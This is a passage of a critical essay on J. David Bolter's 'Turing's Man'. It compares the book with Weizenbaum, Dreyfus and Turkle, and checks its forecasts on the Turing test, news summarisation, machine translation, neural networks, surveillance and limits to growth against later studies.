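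The book angered many AI researchers. Some questioned Weizenbaum's scientific competence, and colleagues called him a "carbon-based chauvinist", according to The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I.* He did not change his mind. At Davos in 2008, two months before his death, he told a panel of technology founders that everything they had discussed was "threatening the image of mankind".

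Bolter made Weizenbaum sound more hostile to the computer metaphor than he was. Weizenbaum called the computer a powerful new metaphor that helps people understand many aspects of the world, but added that it "enslaves the mind that has no other metaphors". That is close to Bolter's advice to avoid both complete rejection and blind acceptance.

Dreyfus had come even closer to the thesis of *Turing's Man*. In 1972 he wrote that people might begin to think of themselves as digital devices and so gradually become more like machines. He feared "subintelligent human beings" more than superintelligent computers. Bolter's central worry was therefore at least twelve years old. Bolter added an explanation of why the metaphor is so attractive to people who work with computers, and a history in which earlier machines had served as similar metaphors.

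Bolter's history makes the danger seem smaller, because Europeans had already compared themselves to clockwork and survived. It also gives readers little help in deciding what to do. His synthetic intelligence keeps a human in charge of the machine, but he did not say which decisions the human should never give up. Weizenbaum did list such decisions, though he may have been wrong about some of them.

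Bolter and Weizenbaum also disagreed about what computers had changed. Weizenbaum denied that there had been a computer revolution. He thought computers had arrived just in time to "entrench and stabilize" institutions that might otherwise have had to reform. Both men could be right, since people can come to see themselves differently while the same banks and armies stay in control, but Bolter hardly considered this possibility.

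### What counts as evidence

Bolter drew his evidence from philosophers, poets and his knowledge of programming, whereas Turkle spent years interviewing and watching children, home-computer owners, hackers and AI researchers. She treated the computer as an object that prompts people to think about themselves. Children argued over whether an electronic toy that played noughts and crosses was alive, and whether it could cheat. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget had found that children decide whether a thing is alive by whether it moves by itself, but the children Turkle studied asked about the toy's psychology.

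Turkle's findings complicate Bolter's idea of Turing's man. Some of the people she met described their own minds as programs, but many others granted that computers could reason and decided that feelings made people special. An older tradition had compared human beings with other animals and defined them as rational. When people compared themselves with computers, they emphasised emotion instead. They were still using the computer to define human nature, as Bolter expected, but they did so by contrast. His definition of Turing's man excludes this response because it requires people to accept that they are information processors. Turkle looked for people who were deeply involved with computers, so her interviews cannot show how common either response was in the population.

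The reactions to ELIZA show that behaviour alone can be hard to interpret. Weizenbaum's secretary may have been deluded, or she may have wanted privacy for the same reason diary writers do. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, once watched the visiting computer scientist Andrei Yershov confide his worries about his wife and children to a version of the Doctor program at Stanford. According to the Computer History Museum's *The Promise of the Doctor Program*, McCorduck saw a connection between a human mind and an artificial one. Hofstadter wrote in 1995 that people read far more understanding into strings of symbols than was warranted. Turkle thought that users project their own complexity onto the program, and by the 2020s she was warning that chatbots offer a pretence of empathy.

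The other authors used different tests. Dreyfus relied on careful descriptions of everyday experience and on the failures of existing programs, so his case was vulnerable whenever a program improved. Hofstadter wanted to build small programs that found analogies in the way people do. The historian of mathematics Judith Grabiner checked claims about programs against the historical record.

Her main case was BACON, a family of programs by Gary Bradshaw, Pat Langley and Simon that rediscovered scientific laws from data. They said it started from the same point as the original scientists. For Kepler's third law, BACON received each planet's distance from the sun and the time it takes to orbit, and found that the cube of the distance varies as the square of the time. But Kepler could not observe these quantities. He had records of where the planets appeared in the sky, and he needed Copernicus's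 theory that they circle the sun before he could calculate the distances and times. The programmers had therefore done much of the hard work before the program began.

Grabiner's example supports Bolter's claim that a person must first translate a real-life problem into symbols. It is also more convincing than most of his own evidence, because she showed where one specific claim was wrong.

### The book's standing among participants

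Grabiner's article also suggests how little *Turing's Man* mattered in the technical and philosophical debate. Like Bolter, she wrote about what AI implies about human nature. She discusses Dreyfus, Searle, Weizenbaum and the philosopher J. R. Lucas, who had argued in 1961 that Gödel's theorem proves minds are not machines. She mentions Turkle in a footnote, but Bolter is not among the article's 47 references. She probably left him out because she was writing about controversies and he had not started one. Timing does not explain the omission, because she was revising a talk from August 1984 and cited several other books published that year.

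One article is weak evidence, but a magazine profile suggests the same thing. *The Black Knight of A.I.* (Science 85, 1985) describes Dreyfus's long fight with the field and mentions Hofstadter, Simon, Papert and the Yale researcher Roger Schank, but not Bolter. A profile of Dreyfus didn't particularly need to mention Bolter. The participants it names had either built programs or said what programs could never do.

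Bolter's standing was much higher among general intellectual readers. *Daedalus* put his essay first in its issue on "Anticipations", Ayer reviewed the book at length and admiringly, and Lasch and Calhoun reviewed it alongside Turkle's. These readers wanted to know what computers meant for culture, and they did not need Bolter to take sides on whether machines could think.

Some people inside AI were interested in that subject too. In his 1968 memo, Papert wrote that he would have preferred to write about how hard everyone finds it to fit people and machines into a single consistent view of the world. This is close to a description of *Turing's Man*. He put the subject aside because he felt a more direct duty to answer Dreyfus.

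## Which of the book's claims held up

Bolter made most of his technical forecasts in the *Daedalus* essay and most of his political ones in the book. He rarely gave dates, but readers can still check some of his claims, such as whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2000. He didn't say what would count against others, such as the claim that computers teach people to accept limits.

### The Turing test

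In *Daedalus*, Bolter wrote that no existing program could take part meaningfully in the Turing test, and that Turing's forecast for 2000 "will probably fail". He was right, as no program passed the test until large language models arrived.

Ayer had doubted the forecast too. He argued in The New York Review of Books that the machine would need the resources of an encyclopedia and "a stock of cunning", which engineers could not supply in the time Turing allowed. This was a good reason. Turing had thought about 125 megabytes of storage would be enough, but one of the models that eventually passed, LLaMa-3.1-405B, has 405 billion adjustable numbers, which fill 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, about 6,500 times Turing's figure. Ayer was wrong, though, to add that no sensible person would pay to build such an all-purpose machine.

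*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reported the first passes in the three-player Turing test. For up to five minutes, an interrogator typed messages to a person and a program at the same time on a split screen, then had to say which was the person. The players were 126 undergraduates in San Diego and 158 online workers, who played 1,023 games. Some models received a "persona" prompt, which told them to act as an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture.

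*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), the journal version, added 396 games of 15 minutes each. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn by then. Both language models in the longer games had the persona prompt. The table shows how often interrogators took the program for the human. Guessing would produce a rate of 50%.

| Program | 5 minutes, with persona | 5 minutes, without persona | 15 minutes |
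|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 73% | 36% | not tested |
| GPT-5 | not tested | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | 56% | 38% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | not tested | 21% | not tested |
| ELIZA | not tested | 23% | 17% |

Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human far more often than they picked the real person. Turing had forecast only that a machine would deceive the interrogator three times in ten, and GPT-4.5 and LLaMa did that even without a persona. Weizenbaum's ELIZA reached 27% among the online workers, which suggests that three in ten is easy to reach. But some people chose ELIZA because they thought an AI would not be so rude or sarcastic, and few people in 1984 expected an AI to talk in any particular way.

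The persona prompt raises doubt about whether the models or the people who wrote it deserve the credit. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen said the models could appear human but were perhaps less able to work out how to do so. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, removed much of this human help by asking ChatGPT 5.2 to write its own prompt. They held the test in Finnish and expected the model to fail, because there is less Finnish text to learn from and everyday Finnish differs greatly from the formal written language. Their games had no time limit and lasted 30 to 100 minutes. Of the 36 judges, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided.

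With so small a sample, the test could easily have missed a modest ability to spot the machine. The researchers also made the model match the length of the human's answers, which removed one clue. Still, the result weakens the objection that the model passes only because a researcher has told it how to behave. People do better when they can hear the conversation. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), which used spoken dialogues, human judges were right about 73% of the time.

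Ayer explained that grandmasters beat chess computers because the machines were bound to overlook some lines of play. Deep Blue could not examine every line either, but it beat the world champion because a program only has to play better than its opponent. Bolter had joked that a chess breakthrough would put only a very small number of masters and grandmasters out of work, but these players kept their profession.

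### News, media and translation

Bolter also wrote in *Daedalus* that people would wait "a long time" for a home computer that could read *The New York Times* and summarise it reliably. About four decades later, chatbots can summarise a newspaper in seconds, though how reliably they do so is still in question.

In the EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged more than 3,000 answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Serious sourcing faults affected 31% of the answers, and major inaccuracies affected 20%. Among the BBC's answers, the share with significant problems had fallen to 37%, from 51% in the BBC's earlier study.

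Chatbots have done better on facts in newer tests. In February 2026, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, put 2,100 questions drawn from same-day BBC reporting to six chatbots. The best answered more than 90% of multiple-choice questions correctly, but their accuracy fell by 11–13% when they had to answer freely. NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard tested AI tools with false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reported that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. Chatbots handle context less well than facts. Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, described chatbots that got facts right but still lent conspiracy theories some legitimacy.

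Bolter's task is easier than most of those in the EBU study, because the user gives the program the newspaper. The assistants in that study had to find the news before reporting it, and missing or wrong attributions were more common than inaccuracies. Bolter correctly forecast a long wait, but he set no standard of reliability, so nobody can say exactly when the wait ended. An editor could test a given program's reliability by checking its summary of a whole issue line by line.

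Bolter's clearest success was his prediction that people would "soon" regard computers as "a full-fledged medium of verbal and visual communication". The World Wide Web made this obvious within about ten years, and most people now carry a smartphone. However, he treated the new medium and AI as separate developments, and they have since merged. The EBU cites a survey in which 7% of people who read news online, and 15% of those under 25, got it from AI assistants.

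Bolter's claim that the project to translate natural languages by machine had failed was already an overstatement when the book appeared. Ziman, in the London Review of Books, rejoiced with Bolter at the failure and thought it had exposed the pretensions of Noam Chomsky's linguistics. But nine years before the book, Locke's encyclopedia article *Machine Translation* (1975) had discussed a number of systems in operation. By Locke's practical standard, machine translation was justified if it was better, faster or cheaper than a human translator.

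By that standard machine translation has succeeded, and millions of people use it every day, but the hope of doing it with hand-written rules of grammar failed. In 2017, Google engineers working on translation designed the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots. Bolter had dismissed machine translation, but work on it produced the technology that overturned his account of how computers store knowledge.

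### From linked symbols to neural networks

Bolter dismissed networks of artificial neurons, writing in *Daedalus* that the early brain machines "were never more than toys". That judgement is defensible for the machines of the 1940s and 1950s. He made a larger mistake a few pages later, when he described AI programs as labels joined by pointers, like his shopping network, and added that "there seems to be no other method" for a digital computer to process such information.

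Another method is the neural network, which consists of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds up the results and passes on a new number. No programmer labels a unit "vegetable". During training, the network guesses the next word of a text, and an algorithm works out how much each weight contributed to the error and adjusts it slightly. After the words "she put the vegetables in her", an untrained network might give "basket" a chance of one in 50,000. After billions of corrections, "basket" is among the likeliest words. The network stores what it has learned about shopping in weights that it also uses for everything else.

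Part of Bolter's description still holds. The machine is digital and finite, and the code it starts with for each word is arbitrary. But training a neural network also gives each word a list of numbers, and words that people use in similar ways end up with similar lists. The programmer does not have to name the concepts or set the boundaries between them. These networks also do not show that the brain is a digital computer, because their units are far simpler than nerve cells.

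The change also undermines his contrast between AI and Freud. Bolter thought an AI programmer could get to the deepest level of a program almost at once, because he had written every label himself. Nobody can understand a network by reading its 405 billion weights, so researchers have to run experiments to find out what its parts do. Such a network is closer to Hofstadter's idea of flexible thought built on unlabelled activity than to anything in Bolter's essay. The flatness Bolter described belonged to symbolic AI and not to computers in general, though this does not mean the network has a Freudian unconscious.

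Bolter also warned that anything "unverbalized" would slip through the network of symbols. Recent tests give mixed evidence. Jones and Bergen found that questions about human experience were among the least effective ways to detect a model, probably because people have written so much about being in love or feeling the wind on their faces. Segersven and Henttonen, however, describe an earlier test among rock climbers in which a model used the slang and got the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Dreyfus would have expected this result, and Bolter's warning may still hold for experience that people seldom write down.

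### The computer metaphor and the hopes for AI

At the end of the *Daedalus* essay, Bolter predicted that AI would "grow in importance as a way of looking at the human mind", whether or not the programs succeeded. The years between 1984 and the first convincing chatbots were a fair test of that prediction. Symbolic AI disappointed its backers, yet psychologists went on describing how the mind encodes, stores and retrieves memories. The computer metaphor for the mind clearly did not depend on the programs' success. But Bolter had listed these terms as already common in 1984, so their survival does not show that the metaphor grew in importance.

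Now that the programs work, if more people come to think of themselves as information processors, it will be hard to tell whether the cause is the metaphor's own appeal or simply how impressive the machines have become.

The Turing tests offer some indirect evidence of how people distinguish themselves from machines. Turing had imagined questions about chess and arithmetic. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games, but made small talk in 61% and asked about opinions, emotions, humour or experiences in 50%. Some even judged a witness to be human for not knowing something, and they were often right. Jones and Bergen suggest that people may now see social intelligence as the part of being human that is hardest for machines to imitate.

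Finnish judges behaved in much the same way. Segersven and Henttonen found that the judges based 41% of their judgements on signs of a personal self, such as memories and tastes, and 33% on language. The judgements based on language were wrong more often than right, because judges took colloquial Finnish as proof of a human author.

These results resemble what Turkle heard from the many people who defined themselves by contrast with the computer. But the evidence is weak, because someone looking for clues in a game is not stating a belief about human nature. To test the prediction properly, researchers would have to ask the same people about the mind over many years, including some who start working closely with computers and some who do not. That would also test Bolter's warning that prolonged work with computers makes anyone liable to become Turing's man.

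Bolter also predicted that the computer metaphor would be absorbed into the culture and AI would "lose its messianic quality". This has not happened. Leading AI companies say they want to build machines that surpass people at almost everything, which is at least as ambitious as Fredkin's talk of the next step in evolution. Bolter's forecast can't be proved wrong, however, because he said only that the change would come "eventually".

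Bolter expected programs that "perform various functions well and others less well", and he seems to have thought that such a mixed record would lower expectations. The record is mixed, and Segersven and Henttonen call the uneven abilities of current models "jagged". But great hopes for AI have survived, perhaps because each new model lacks some of the weaknesses of the last.

### Options, destiny and totalitarianism

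The book's boldest political claim is that computers might not suit a totalitarian regime at all, "at least in its classic form". George Orwell had assumed in *Nineteen Eighty-Four* that totalitarian purpose could be combined with modern technology. In passages that Lehmann-Haupt quotes, Bolter argues that totalitarian leaders succeeded because they could harness the "Faustian commitment of will". He says Turing's man lacks that intensity and thinks in options instead of destiny. A computer age that produces no Michelangelo or Goethe is therefore "perhaps less likely to produce a Hitler or even a Napoleon".

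The argument is weak where it assumes that a dictatorship needs its subjects' commitment. A government that can watch people by computer needs fewer zealous informers, and it can control citizens who don't believe in much. China censors the internet for more than a billion people. Police in its Xinjiang region have used software that combines data from checkpoints, cameras and phones to pick out people to investigate. The claim is false if it means that computers and severe political control do not coexist.

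Hopes like Bolter's returned with the internet. NetFuture's *The Future Does Not Compute* describes people who praised computer networks for subverting authority, some of whom saw support in the networks for "a principle of anarchy". Many of the same people also warned that governments and corporations would use the technology for oppression. Bolter had likewise expected Turing's man to lean towards anarchy, but he gave much less weight to the possibility of oppression.

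The qualification "in its classic form" makes a narrower version of the claim hard to refute, because a defender can always say that a modern surveillance state is not the classic kind. To test it, historians would have to decide in advance which features define the classic form, such as a cult of the leader and compulsory mass rallies, and then check whether governments that rely on digital surveillance give them up. The remark about Hitler and Napoleon is just as hard to test, because such figures are rare and four decades without one would prove little about computers.

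### Limits and conservation

Bolter also argued that computers would replace the idea of endless progress with what Lasch quotes as a "finite world view". According to a Dutch review, *Alles veilig* ("All Safe"), Bolter reasoned that people who use computers think in stages and always know the limits of what the machine can do. That experience becomes a metaphor for the wider world, one with no room for infinity or boundless growth, in which every solution is only one of several and will give way to another. The reviewer thought time would tell whether Bolter's reassurance was justified, and advised readers not to let it lull them to sleep.

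The first step has weakened over time. Programmers in 1984 constantly ran out of memory, but memory became so cheap that many programmers now seldom think about it. AI researchers have also learned something close to the opposite lesson. They repeatedly got better results by making networks larger and training them on more text, so the people who built the most famous programs learned to respond to a limit by buying more computers.

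The reviewer noted that if growth has limits, as Bolter held, money for humane uses of computers, such as historical databases, has to be taken from other work, and Bolter seemed to want to take it from AI. The reviewer worried that this "vulnerable little field" could very easily be killed off. AI now needs so much electricity that in 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy twenty years of power from a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which the owner would restart to help supply data centres.

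Bolter supported his argument by observing that "computers figure largely in all facets of conservation and rational consumption". Lasch called this irrelevant, since conservation is a political question and computers alone would do nothing to bring it about. Lasch's objection has held up better. Computers do help engineers save fuel and balance power grids, but they also help oil companies find new deposits, and how people use computers depends on prices and laws.

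To test whether computing saves resources overall, analysts would have to subtract the energy and materials that computers consume from the savings they make possible elsewhere. It is harder to test whether computing makes people more modest. Researchers could compare programmers with similar people in other jobs, before and after years of work, and ask both groups how much growth they think is possible and how much they consume. Bolter offered no evidence of this kind, and the industry that the programmers he described went on to build has shown little sign of a finite world view.
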